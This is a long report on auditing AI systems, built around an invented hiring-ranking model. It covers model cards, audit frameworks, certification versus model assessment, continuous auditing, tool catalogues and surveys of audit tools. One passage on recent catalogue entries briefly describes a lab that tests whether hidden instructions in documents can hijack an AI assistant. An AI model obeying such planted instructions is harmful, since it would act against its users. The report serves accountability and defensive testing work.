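Customers and regulators can also enforce a written claim. An employer could write the selection rates from the vendor's model card into their contract. Under the AI Act, a company that gives the authorities misleading information about a high-risk system can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3%.

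The reply is much less convincing when a document is incomplete. If the vendor leaves out results by sex, the model card contains no false figure for anyone to refute. Penalties for false statements might even encourage vendors to leave information out. Wan and colleagues note that reporting risks may attract lawsuits, and that copyright cases discourage companies from disclosing their training data. Enforcement therefore works best when a law or contract specifies which fields the vendor must complete.

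To verify the ranking model's card, an auditor first has to confirm that the model on sale is version 3, for example by comparing a digital fingerprint of the model file with one the vendor recorded at release. The auditor also needs the 400 test applications, the cut-off and permission to run the model. If the selection rates match those on the card, the vendor reported its test correctly. It may still have picked applications that made the model look good, so the auditor should repeat the test with new ones.

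To check a claim about training data, an auditor needs the records themselves or a sample the auditor selects, since another summary from the vendor would only repeat the claim. The auditor also needs to know how each figure is defined. Meta's model card for Llama 4 lists greenhouse gas emissions from training as 1,999 tons under one accounting method and zero under another, which factors in the company's clean energy. Both figures could be correct, but an auditor cannot check either without Meta's energy records.

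To establish why the vendor made a decision, the auditor needs minutes, messages and change logs from the time, preferably in a form nobody can rewrite later. Arnold and colleagues designed FactSheets so that suppliers can add new results but can't remove old ones, and every change to the service requires a new version. Even a perfect archive at the vendor would not show whether recruiters follow the card's advice against automatic rejection. To find that out, the auditor has to visit the employer and see whether anyone reads the applications below the cut-off.

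## Frameworks for auditing a system from design to monitoring, since 2020

By 2020 an auditor of the ranking model could calculate selection rates with a fairness toolkit, search for damaging edits with an attack library, and ask the vendor for a model card. But no established procedure set out which to do first, what result would be bad enough to delay a release, or who could delay it.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons why separate measurements are not enough. A model can pass every engineering test and still do harm, just as a power plant can produce electricity reliably while polluting its surroundings. No metric can settle whether false positives matter more than false negatives, because that is a question about values. Decisions that are sensible individually can also combine badly. For example, one team at the vendor might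 train the ranking model on past hiring decisions because it has plenty of them, while another might recommend a strict cut-off because recruiters have little time. Together, these choices could prevent nearly all women from reaching a recruiter.

At least 63 initiatives had published principles for ethical AI by then, but few proven methods existed for applying them. Raji and colleagues, eight of whom worked at Google, borrowed methods from older industries. Medical device makers keep a design history file, which records how they developed and checked each product. Aerospace engineers use failure modes and effects analysis, in which they list the ways a product could fail, work out the consequences of each failure, and deal with the worst first.

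### The internal audit framework of 2020

Raji and colleagues designed their framework for internal auditors, who examine a product before its launch. It has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They illustrate the stages with an invented consultancy and two invented clients. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

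In the scoping stage, the auditors do little work on the system itself. They read the product team's requirements document and statement of the principles the product should meet, and they look for similar products elsewhere. They then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which sets out who might be harmed and how badly. At worst, the photo booth could annoy or exclude some customers, while a mistake by the screening tool could separate a family or lead to a child's death.

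In the mapping stage, the auditors map the system and the people involved to establish who built what. They read the records of earlier versions and interview engineers about assumptions that the metrics leave out. They also begin the failure analysis. For example, the booth could fail to work for autistic people whose expressions its designers did not expect, or for customers from cultures with more formal ideas about smiling. False alarms from the screening tool could overwhelm staff and break up families that might have recovered.

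During artifact collection, the auditors use a checklist of documents that developers should already have, including model cards and datasheets. If a document is missing, the auditors may require the team to write it, or may reconstruct it themselves. The smile detector was trained on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. CelebA's datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in it are 45 or younger, so an auditor would want to test the booth on older customers.

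During testing, the auditors try to provoke the failures they ranked highest. They may vary families' details to see whether the screening tool associates abuse with race or poverty. This stage produces test results and a chart that rates each risk as high, medium or low by likelihood and severity. In the example, the smile detector works less well for some under-represented groups. Both products also raise privacy concerns, since one handles faces and the other handles children's records.

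In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage. They agree on a plan with the engineers for reducing the risks, collect all the documents in a design history file, and write a summary report. The consultancy could approve the booth once the team has retrained the detector on more varied pictures, switched off the smile trigger by default, and explained how the booth stores photographs. The consultancy might suspend or cancel the screening tool.

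Real companies sometimes cancel products too. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) notes that Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

Raji and colleagues call their procedure "validated", but their examples only show how the documents fit together. Because the clients are invented, the examples can't show whether an audit team could stop a profitable product. The framework also doesn't specify which systems should be audited or how much unequal treatment is acceptable. The researchers acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and note that in aviation and medicine internal audits are only one part of a wider system of checks.

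### Six other frameworks

Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist* (Madaio and colleagues, 2020) is for developers. Its six stages, from "envision" to "evolve", match steps product teams already take, such as code reviews and the review before launch. One of the first items is whether the system should exist. At each stage up to launch, the team looks for possible harms and changes the design to reduce them. If it can't reduce them, it records why and considers abandoning the product. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes how 48 practitioners helped write the list. Microsoft still offers the 2020 version on its website.

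The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote its framework mainly for auditors. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists 31 practices under four headings: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each practice comes with questions to ask and evidence to collect. For example, to check that an agency has clear goals for a system, auditors collect its plans and judge whether the goals are measurable and whether the system does the job better than the agency's conventional methods. They then interview managers, developers, users and civil-liberties advocates to find out whether they understand the goals. GAO also advises agencies that buy a system to secure access to its data, models and parameters in the contract. GAO's topic page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still presents the framework as guidance for agencies.

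Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022) designed *capAI* for companies that would have to show that a high-risk system complied with the EU's AI Act. The company fills in a confidential review protocol that covers five stages, from design to retirement. It also prepares a short datasheet for the EU's public database and a scorecard for customers, and outsiders normally see only these two summaries. Floridi and colleagues last revised the procedure in July 2022, two years before the Act came into force, so a company using it in 2026 would have to check every item against the final text.

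The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is broader still. Organisations use it to assign responsibilities ("govern"), identify risks in context ("map"), assess them ("measure") and act on them ("manage"). arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a guide for software architects, describes it as a process rather than a fixed set of controls, and OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists it as voluntary and non-binding. According to a notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the framework is being revised, and the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Auditors who cite the framework should therefore name the version.

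Singapore's AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022 and released as open-source software in 2023, combines a framework with a toolkit. The software tests a model's fairness, robustness and explainability, and the company using it answers questions about its procedures and attaches documents as evidence. AI Verify then produces a report, but it sets no ethical standard that a model must meet. Singapore extended the framework to generative AI in 2025.

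ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures that govern how it develops or uses AI. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets these requirements. A companion standard from July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those bodies, including their auditors' competence.

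| Framework | Who applies it | Lifecycle stages | Evidence demanded | Pass or fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues | Internal auditors, with the product team | Proposal to release | Requirements, interviews, model cards, datasheets, test results | No; the report informs the launch decision |
| *AI Fairness Checklist* | The development team | First idea to monitoring | Fairness criteria, user tests, reasons for leaving a harm in place | No |
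| GAO | Government auditors, other assessors and agencies | Design to monitoring | Plans, charters, data records, test results, interviews | No overall grade |
| *capAI* | The company that provides the system | Design to retirement | Review protocol, datasheet, scorecard | No mark of its own; supports the company's claim to meet the AI Act |
| NIST | Any organisation | Design to decommissioning | The organisation decides | No |
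| AI Verify | Developers and users of a system | Process checks across the lifecycle; tests on the finished model | Test results, answers about procedures, documents | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation, then a certification body | All stages the organisation manages | Policies, risk and impact assessments, records, interviews | Yes, for the organisation |

### Certifying an organisation and assessing a model

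Of these frameworks, only ISO/IEC 42001 leads to formal certification, and the certificate covers the management system. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a review of current practice from standards bodies, lists products, processes, management systems and persons among the things an assessor can examine. A certificate for one of these is little evidence about the quality of another.

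Suppose the ranking model's vendor applies for certification. Its written procedure requires a fairness test before each release and a manager's decision on any gap. In the test of version 3, the model selects 30% of women and 45% of men. The manager records the gap, judges it tolerable because a recruiter reviews the ranking, and schedules another test in six months.

The certification auditor finds a completed impact assessment, a dated test report and a signature from someone authorised to accept the risk. The vendor can be certified because ISO/IEC 42001 contains no minimum selection ratio and lets organisations set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A second auditor assesses the model itself and requires a selection ratio of at least 0.8. The model fails because its measured ratio is 0.67.

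Neither auditor has made a mistake. The certificate gives an employer some reason to expect that the vendor will test version 4, while the employer can learn nothing about version 4 from an assessment of version 3. A start-up with no written procedures might build a model that passes an assessment easily and then ruin it in the next update. If the vendor's own policy promised equal treatment, as its brochure does, a strict certification auditor might still object to the manager's decision, but on the grounds that the vendor had broken its own rules.

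The EU AI Act's conformity assessment applies to individual high-risk systems. ICAEW's *How to prepare for the EU AI Act's conformity assessments* quotes a manager at the certification company BSI, who says the procedure comes largely from product-testing regulation. A system that passes gets a CE mark, as toys and lifts do. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not replace the assessment.

### How widely to look

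Frameworks also differ in how much they leave for the auditor to discover. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the American non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, distinguishes four breadths of inquiry.

An exploratory inquiry starts without a fixed list of harms. An auditor might ask rejected warehouse applicants, recruiters and disability groups what goes wrong, and learn that the software garbles CVs with two columns. In a structured inquiry, the auditor works through a known set of harms, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and security failures. A focused inquiry examines one harm by several methods, or checks compliance with a procedural requirement. The auditor could study the treatment of women by combining matched applications, interviews with recruiters and a review of the training data. A specific inquiry applies a defined test, such as whether the selection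 ratio reaches 0.8.

Bogen finds that specific results are often the most effective way to get an organisation to act, because they can trigger a required repair or keep a product off the market. But she warns against pursuing them at the expense of broader inquiry. An auditor who calculated only the selection ratio would not learn about the two-column CVs. The internal audit framework of 2020 moves from open questions in scoping to particular failures in testing. ISO/IEC 42001 certification is a focused inquiry on this scale, because the auditor checks procedural requirements.

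An audit's breadth does not depend on whether the auditor is independent. A vendor can run a very specific test on its own system, and a university can explore a system without a list of things to check. Bogen also points out that exercises with the same name may need different people. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, calls for a varied group that is free to explore if the aim is to discover harms, but specialists with a fixed protocol may be better at testing a known safeguard.

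### Continuous auditing

An audit of a hiring system before launch goes out of date when the model, the applicants or the employer's cut-off score changes. In *AuditMAI*, Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024) borrow an idea from financial auditing. They propose collecting evidence automatically while a system runs, so that auditors can repeat their checks with little extra work. They observe that earlier methods, including the internal audit framework of 2020, pay little attention to the software and data formats that automatic collection would need.

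Their process has four steps. The auditors first choose their questions, then decide which records would answer them and how to combine records from different components. Software collects the records while the system runs, and the auditors analyse them and report their findings. For the ranking model, the vendor could store the model version, score and cut-off for every application. If applicants' sex were also on file, a ready-made query could calculate selection rates by sex each week.

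Waltersdorfer and colleagues derived their requirements from two industrial projects. In one, a federal agency used machine learning to extract details from environmental permits, and its staff wanted to track the system's average confidence for each type of detail. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model can assign high confidence to wrong answers. The agency also logged users' corrections, which are more informative. In the other project, small companies pooled health data on a shared platform. One question was whether the software had checked patients' consent when it collected the data, and a log is a good way to verify this. But automatic logs are useful only for questions that somebody anticipated when setting them up.

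The researchers' prototype, AuditBox, implements only part of the proposal, and they had not yet carried out a full evaluation. Frequent testing also increases the risk of false alarms. If the vendor compares men and women every week at the usual 5% significance threshold, the tests have about a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year, even if the model treats both groups identically. The vendor would need a stricter threshold or a rule that combines several weeks of results. GAO similarly tells agencies to decide in advance how much change in a model or its data is acceptable.

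### What auditors used in practice

Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed people connected with AI auditing and received 152 replies, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. Only 7% of these auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. Most had built their own procedures, often for one kind of product. The survey also listed ready-made tools such as AI Fairness 360, and 38% of the auditors said they used none of them.

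Two audits of companies that screen job candidates used different methods. Academics under contract to pymetrics examined its code and tested the system on deliberately biased data. ORCAA, an auditing consultancy, reviewed HireVue's documentation and interviewed people inside and outside the company. Both companies could advertise an outside audit, but an employer choosing between them could not compare the results. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting its audit, and the company required readers of the report to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

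The auditors most often lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time, which a standard method would not have given them. Of the 43 who answered a question about unmet needs, 28 (65%) lacked this commitment and 23 (53%) lacked the power to require changes before deployment. Four in five had recommended changes that the organisation did not make. An internal audit lead at a social media company said colleagues resisted investigating their data because they would find a problem and then have to fix it.

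The survey was small, and 90 of the respondents were in the United States. It also predates the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, so the 7% may well be too low for 2026. The lack of commitment is more likely to have persisted, since most of these frameworks are voluntary and a remediation plan is not binding unless management agrees to it.

### Vague frameworks and box-ticking

Critics complain that frameworks are too vague to constrain anyone and that companies treat them as boxes to tick. A vendor can follow the NIST framework, set its own tolerance for unequal selection rates, and release the ranking model whatever the ratio. More exact items would limit that freedom but would also be easier to tick. According to The Nexus of Privacy's *Algorithmic Justice League audits the auditors*, the privacy group EPIC warned that impact assessments required by a proposed American law could become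 "box-checking exercises". Verma and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". A company that knows what auditors look for can learn to produce the right files without building a better model.

In the survey, 47% of respondents wanted future regulation to define what an audit involves, and 53% wanted standards and guidelines without a fixed definition. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing firm Parity, feared that a loose requirement would attract dishonest firms to the business. Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA feared that a legal definition would be too narrow.

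There is a strong case for flexibility in choosing what to examine, because a photo booth and a child-abuse screening tool need different tests, and no single measure of fairness suits both. Madaio, Chen and colleagues argue in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* that general-purpose checklists can lack the detail a team needs to use them, so teams have to adapt them. But a team adapting a checklist can also delete the awkward items.

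Flexibility about what counts as an acceptable result is much harder to defend once a test has begun. Bogen recommends that evaluators define the acceptable range beforehand. The vendor and the employer could agree in March on the groups, the cut-off and the minimum ratio, and on delaying the release if the model falls short. The manager who accepted a ratio of 0.67 would then have had to break an agreement to do so, not just make a judgement. Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions and suggest that auditors ask engineers to describe how they assessed a risk. An engineer can answer "Did you consider bias?" with a tick and little thought, but has to think about the risk to explain why the model learned from one firm's hiring decisions.

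None of this helps much if the auditor is reluctant to report a failure. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites cases in other fields where auditors were compromised because the audited organisation selected, paid or employed them. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) reports similar criticism of the private bodies that assess high-risk systems under contract to the providers. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) predicts that traditional auditing firms, standards bodies and venture capital will shape much of the field. ISO's rules prohibit certification bodies from consulting for the organisations they certify, but the vendor of the ranking model would still choose and pay its certifier.

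## Catalogues of tools and how they classify them, since 2020

An auditor who follows one of these frameworks still has to find a tool for each step. The 2020 internal audit framework, for example, includes a step in which auditors provoke the failures they ranked highest, but it doesn't list software for this. A catalogue should shorten the search, because the auditor of the ranking model can pick a purpose, such as fairness, or a lifecycle stage and get a list of tools to compare.

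### What a catalogue's makers have to decide

The people who compile a catalogue first decide what counts as a tool. An auditor may miss a useful standard if the catalogue includes only software and checklists, but has more to sift through if it also includes training courses and company pledges.

Catalogue makers then choose the labels and who assigns them. Toolmakers know their products best, but they have a reason to claim every label because each one makes the tool appear in more searches. Outsiders are more impartial but may have only a short description to work from. A language model can label thousands of entries cheaply, but someone has to check for mistakes.

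Checking the quality of tools takes a catalogue's makers the most time. Confirming that a link works takes seconds, while testing a fairness library on a model with known faults could take days. The makers also need a rule for old entries, because an unmaintained attack library may no longer run, while Microsoft's 2020 fairness checklist works as well as it did when it was new.

### Academic typologies

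In 2020, Jessica Morley and colleagues published one of the first systematic typologies of tools. They checked more than 1,000 search results, reviewed 425 sources and placed the tools they found on a grid. One axis lists five ethical principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability (making a system understandable and accountable). The other lists the stages of development, from the business case to monitoring.

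The fullest cell in the grid was explicability during testing, which included methods such as LIME and SHAP. Nearly all the tools for beneficence belonged to the planning stages, and the deployment column was almost empty. Morley and colleagues suggested that explaining a prediction looks like a problem mathematics can solve, while a system's effects on people are hard to turn into a simple, general tool. They also found that most of the tools offered little help with using them in practice, so even a full cell can contain nothing that an ordinary developer could use.

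In *Putting AI ethics to work*, Ayling and Chapman began with 169 documents and dropped those that only stated or discussed principles. The remaining 39 included AI Fairness 360, datasheets, model cards and a public database of AI incidents. They labelled each tool by the stage it applied to, who would apply it, who would use its results, and its methods. They took many of the labels for methods from older practices such as environmental impact assessment and financial auditing.

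Developers and product managers were the most likely to apply the tools, and senior managers were the most likely to use the results. Only two tools involved a system's users in applying them, and only one involved the "voiceless", a category that includes refugees, the poor and the natural environment. Almost all the tools were for self-assessment, and only five involved outside verification or some form of public record. The ranking model's vendor could complete most of them without showing applicants the results. Environmental impact assessments, by contrast, usually include a public consultation.

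The two typologies disagree about which stages have many tools. Morley and colleagues found the biggest cluster in testing, while Ayling and Chapman found that many tools applied to the business case and design. A likely reason is that Ayling and Chapman did not try to cover research on computational methods, which supplies most of the tools for explaining a finished model. They also had to define "audit", because the documents used the word loosely. They classified a tool as an impact assessment if it assessed possible future effects and as an audit if it examined ongoing activities, whatever its makers called it.

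Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, examined fewer tools more closely. They found 57 candidates in 2021 and chose 27 ethics toolkits that varied in form and showed some sign of use. Technology companies helped make 16 of the 27. They did not intend the sample to be representative, so these numbers are weak evidence about the whole field.

The main finding was that the toolkits' recommendations did not match the work they helped people do. Many described fairness as both a social and a technical problem and urged developers to consult the people a system affects, but most supplied technical tasks for individual developers or data scientists. They rarely explained how to choose whom to consult, or what a developer should do when a manager wants to release the product anyway. One exception, the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, gives community groups questions to ask officials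 and vendors. *The ethico-politics of design toolkits*, a later review of such research, likewise argues that most toolkits treat ethics too narrowly to bring about much change.

Someone who labels tools from their makers' descriptions could classify a toolkit under "public participation" because it recommends consulting job applicants, even if it contains no help with consulting them.

### How the OECD fills its catalogue

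The OECD runs one of the largest catalogues, the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Its definition of "tools" covers almost anything that makes AI more trustworthy, from code to staff workshops. The OECD published the underlying framework, *Tools for trustworthy AI*, in 2021 to help people compare ways of putting its AI principles into practice.

The OECD sorts tools into three types. Technical tools address issues such as bias, robustness and security. Procedural tools give guidance on running a process, and include risk management methods and codes of conduct. Educational tools train people or raise awareness. The technical and procedural definitions overlap, since both include standards and certification. The OECD also labels tools by their objective, lifecycle stage and intended users.

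Anyone can submit a tool to the OECD's catalogue, even one they did not make. The OECD also collects popular projects automatically from GitHub, measuring popularity by stars (similar to bookmarks) and forks (copies made by other developers). Its explanation gives the threshold as the 99th percentile in one passage and as the 90th percentile for each OECD principle in another. Popularity is weak evidence that a tool gives correct results or suits a particular audit.

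ChatGPT labels the GitHub projects by principle, purpose, lifecycle stage and intended user. A review follows, but the OECD's explanation does not identify the reviewers or give an error rate.

Twice a year, the OECD invites organisations to update their entries, and it says it removes any that go two years without an update. This should remove some abandoned projects, but an organisation could update its description without fixing the software, and a sound checklist could be removed because its makers saw no need to change it.

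The OECD says its Secretariat "vets submissions to ensure accuracy and objectivity", but in a disclaimer on the same page it says that the OECD and its members have not vetted or endorsed the tools. The likeliest explanation for this apparent contradiction is that staff check the description but not the tool. Some recent descriptions fit this reading, such as one noting that a Korean record-keeping product is at an early stage and does not certify compliance with the law, which a vendor might have preferred to leave out. An auditor can take such an entry as a fair summary of what a tool is for, but has no assurance that the tool works.

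### What the newest entries look like

Of the 20 newest entries in mid-November 2026, all added since 12 October, the OECD labelled 13 technical and seven procedural. It also labelled one of the technical entries, a directory that grades the security of software connectors for AI agents, as educational. The list gave a lifecycle stage for only five of the 20, all of them technical. If the list shows all the labels, an auditor who filtered by stage would miss all seven procedural tools.

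These 20 may not resemble the older entries, many of which came from GitHub. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (2026) maps how the whole catalogue is distributed across the OECD's objectives, but it uses the OECD's labels without checking them, so any labelling mistakes carry over into its results.

Three of the November entries show how much the labels depend on judgement. TrustEval is a toolkit that generates new test questions for each run and uses a second model to evaluate the answers. The Indirect Prompt Injection Lab tests whether hidden instructions in a document can hijack an AI assistant. The third entry is a 13-point checklist for companies in Qatar that use AI tools with personal data. The table compares the OECD's labels with labels assigned by hand from the descriptions, using the OECD's names for lifecycle stages and the audit stages of Ojewale and colleagues.

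| Entry | OECD: type | OECD: lifecycle stage | By hand: type | By hand: lifecycle stage | By hand: audit stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustEval | Technical | Verify and validate; deploy; operate and monitor | Technical | Verify and validate | Performance analysis |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Lab | Technical | Verify and validate | Technical | Verify and validate | Performance analysis |
| Qatar data protection checklist | Procedural | None in the list | Procedural | Plan and design; deploy; operate and monitor | Standards identification and management |

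The types match in all three cases, but the stages match only for the Lab. TrustEval measures how a finished model behaves. Someone could run it again after release, which would justify "operate and monitor", but nothing in its description concerns putting a model into service. The OECD's labels make more sense if they record when people might use a tool, whereas the hand labels follow the rule of Kuehnert and colleagues and record what the tool addresses.

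The checklist covers impact assessments, contracts with AI suppliers and data breaches, so it applies at several stages. A compliance officer who filtered for "operate and monitor" would not find the questions about breaches if the checklist had no stage label.

The Lab's label is correct, but it doesn't show that the Lab tests only a mock customer-support assistant. The Lab runs five attacks on this assistant, with no defence and with each of four defences, on three models, which makes 75 combinations. An auditor would have to adapt the code before learning anything about a client's own system.

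### The World Privacy Forum's review

*Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report for the American non-profit World Privacy Forum, covers tools that governments and international bodies promote. Kaye and Dixon looked at more than 30 items and reviewed in detail the 18 that met their definition of an AI governance tool. They found that seven of the 18 (39%) mentioned, recommended or contained at least one method they considered unsuitable. The methods were SHAP, LIME and fairness measures based on the American four-fifths rule.

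Kaye and Dixon call such uses "off-label", the term for prescribing a drug for a condition it was not approved to treat. The term fits the four-fifths rule well, because programmers have built the 80% threshold from this American hiring rule into general fairness software. A lender in Singapore could use that software without knowing where the threshold came from.

However, the 39% is a poor measure of how often governments recommend bad methods, because the sample was not random and merely mentioning a method was enough to count. Singapore's AI Verify uses SHAP in its software, but the US Government Accountability Office only named AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance. Kaye and Dixon flagged that library because one of its methods draws on research that used the 80% threshold. Singapore's financial regulator was also counted, although one of its documents warned that SHAP and LIME might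 themselves introduce bias. The methods also have legitimate uses, including in an audit of the ranking model.

The OECD's catalogue was one of the seven. Kaye and Dixon report at least 12 affected entries in their main findings and list 15 in an appendix. They counted the whole catalogue as one tool, so the number of affected entries does not change the 39%.

Their objection to missing instructions is stronger. Dixon told VentureBeat (*Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*) that a tool for removing bias might come without information about the setting it was made for or any conflicts of interest. A catalogue can spread such a tool to people who cannot tell that it does not suit their system.

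Andrews reports in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* that Karine Perset, who led the OECD's work on AI governance, agreed with the critics' concerns. Perset said the organisation could not vet every tool and did not endorse any, but was working on a way for people to report problems. Kaye told Hendrix (2024), in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, that the OECD had also discussed better documentation. Both critics belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and Dixon had helped to create the catalogue. The disclaimer about vetting was still in place in November 2026.

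### The British portfolio

The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published a portfolio of AI assurance techniques in June 2023. It centres on case studies in which organisations describe how they used a technique on a real system. The techniques include impact assessments, bias audits and performance tests.

A case study can show an auditor what data an audit needed and what it found, which a label can't. For example, the auditor of the ranking model could learn from another employer's bias audit of hiring software. The OECD also lets users submit accounts of their experience to supplement its entries.

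Case studies are biased because organisations have little reason to publicise failed audits. The Centre also developed the portfolio with techUK, a trade association, and Kaye and Dixon note that some of the products in it come from techUK's members. They also found SHAP in some of the case studies. Like the OECD, the British government states that including a technique does not mean endorsing it.

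### What a purpose label leaves out

Sorting tools by purpose works well for finding tools on a topic and for spotting neglected topics, as Morley and colleagues did with their grid. It works less well for choosing a tool. An auditor of the ranking model who looks for fairness tools would find both AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's fairness checklist. AI Fairness 360 is a software library that the auditor can use with a table of scores and applicants' sex, even if the vendor refuses to talk, and another auditor can recalculate the result. The checklist produces a record of what a team discussed. It is meant for the vendor's own developers, and an outsider can do little with it unless they cooperate.

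Two of the OECD's newest entries also concern fairness. One is a benchmark for AI tutors, which is not useful for ranking applicants. The other, AI Bias Auditing Tool, is a program for beginners that uses Fairlearn to calculate the demographic parity difference from a table of decisions. Its description mentions no margin of error, so a beginner might trust a result from 40 applications as much as one from 400.

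Adding the type of tool helps only a little. It separates the library from the checklist, but the newest "technical" entries also include a set of 10,000 pairs of harmful and safe answers, and software for proving that a chip is genuine. The newest "procedural" entries include a voluntary charter for cybersecurity firms, which an auditor could cite but not carry out. Kaye and Dixon's classification is finer, with separate labels for general guidance, assessment questions, process steps, technical methods, software and scoring, and a tool can have several labels.

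Counting tools by purpose can overstate how well a field is served, because ten libraries that all calculate the same selection ratio are little more useful to an auditor than one.

Kaye and Dixon want toolmakers to state who developed and paid for a tool, when they released it, what tests they ran on it, and where people should not use it. For auditors, the most useful addition to that list would be the access a tool requires. An auditor who can only submit applications through an employer's website could then rule out the checklist and any tool that needs the model's gradients before downloading anything.

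## Which stages the tools cover: the counts since 2022

Two research teams have counted tools by stage on a large scale. Ojewale and colleagues began collecting tools in 2022 and sorted them by audit stage, while Kuehnert and colleagues sorted theirs by lifecycle stage in 2025. Both found plenty of tools for technical work on a model and few that involve the people it affects. The counts support that conclusion fairly well, but they are weaker evidence about where a new tool would do the most good.

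### The count by audit stage

The survey by Ojewale and colleagues came out of a project on open-source audit tools that Deborah Raji led at the Mozilla Foundation. In August 2022 the researchers listed 148 tools from academic papers, news articles, government reports and older lists. More than half (79) came from projects and organisations they already knew through their work.

They grouped the tools into 21 categories by purpose and then searched Google and GitHub for more, combining each category's name with words such as "audit" and "accountability". They read Google's results 30 at a time and stopped after two pages in a row without an audit tool. By October 2022 they had added 181 tools, and by September 2023 another 61. They sorted the final 390 tools into 30 categories and seven stages.

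| Audit stage | Tools | Share of 390 | What the stage contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards identification and management | 184 | 47% | 75 statements of principle and similar documents, 41 checklists and other self-assessments, 6 methods for setting standards with affected groups |
| Performance analysis | 116 | 30% | 63 tools for accuracy or safety, 33 for explanation, 27 for fairness, 2 for qualitative analysis |
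| Harms discovery | 43 | 11% | Incident databases, bug bounties, lists of systems in use |
| Data collection | 42 | 11% | Scrapers, data donation, browser automation |
| Advocacy | 13 | 3% | Legal search, organising, shared spaces for advocates |
| Transparency infrastructure | 12 | 3% | Controlled interfaces to models and data |
| Audit communication | 2 | 1% | Charts of datasets |

The stage counts add up to 412 because some tools belong to more than one stage. A summary table in the same preprint gives slightly higher numbers for six of the seven stages, including 194 for standards and 126 for performance analysis. The higher numbers may come from counting a tool once for each category it falls into, since the four categories of performance analysis add up to 125, much closer to 126 than to 116. The order of the stages is the same in both sets of numbers.

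All these figures come from the preprint, which covers 390 tools. The later, published version covers 435, and *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) cites that total.

Ojewale and colleagues describe a six-to-one imbalance between tools for "evaluation" and tools for harms discovery, advocacy and communication. The evaluation group has 354 entries, covering standards, performance analysis and the two stages for gathering evidence, while the other group has 58. More than half of the evaluation entries are standards tools, and only 8% of those include any code or data, so an auditor who needs to measure the ranking model has far fewer than 354 tools to choose from.

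Some of the finer categories have few or no tools. The survey found only two tools for qualitative analysis. For the ranking model, this kind of analysis might mean reading a few dozen rejected applications closely to see what they have in common. The survey also found no registry of audit reports, so an employer who wanted to know whether anyone had audited the vendor's model would have to search the web or ask the vendor.

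The 13 advocacy tools differ widely. People who fight algorithmic cuts to public benefits share resources on the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub. The Para app helps delivery and taxi drivers avoid bad offers from the algorithms that assign them work. The list also includes Westlaw, a commercial database of court cases, because a lawyer could use it to find precedents for a claim.

### What practitioners said about the tools

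The researchers also held 27 interviews with 35 people at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities, newsrooms and non-profits. They found the interviewees through their own contacts and referrals, and 22 of the interviews were in North America. They sorted the answers into the seven stages after the interviews and had not asked about the stages, so the list did not prompt complaints about any particular stage.

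Interviewees had many complaints about standards, even though that stage has the most tools. One interviewee at a large technology company said that many organisations "don't even know where to start". A civil-society auditor wanted guidance on the parts of an audit unrelated to fairness. A government auditor described combining several open-source tools to cover explainability, privacy and transparency, and said that this takes expertise. Another civil-society auditor worried that legislators were putting the word "audit" into policies before anyone had settled what auditors should measure.

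The interviewees wanted standards that were uniform enough to make audits comparable and specific enough to fit a particular system, two aims that partly conflict. One person at a large technology company suggested combining them through a legal minimum that every organisation must meet, more precise technical methods that it should follow, and best practices that it could adopt to go further. For the ranking model, the law might require a test of selection rates, a technical guide might specify the sample size, and an ambitious vendor might also interview rejected applicants.

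Interviewees also doubted whether some performance analysis tools work. An auditor at a start-up was not convinced "of the validity, even, of some of those methods". Outsiders often can't check, because 30.1% of performance analysis tools and 42.4% of explanation tools are proprietary, compared with 22.1% of all tools. An employee of a large technology company said the company wanted to keep improving its model, but a published evaluation would then describe a different version from the one people were using.

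Several auditors preferred to build their own tools, sometimes for reasons other than the quality of existing ones. One said that controlling the data sources, or the way algorithms connect to them, "gives you power" within the organisation, so a better shared tool would not necessarily persuade that auditor to switch.

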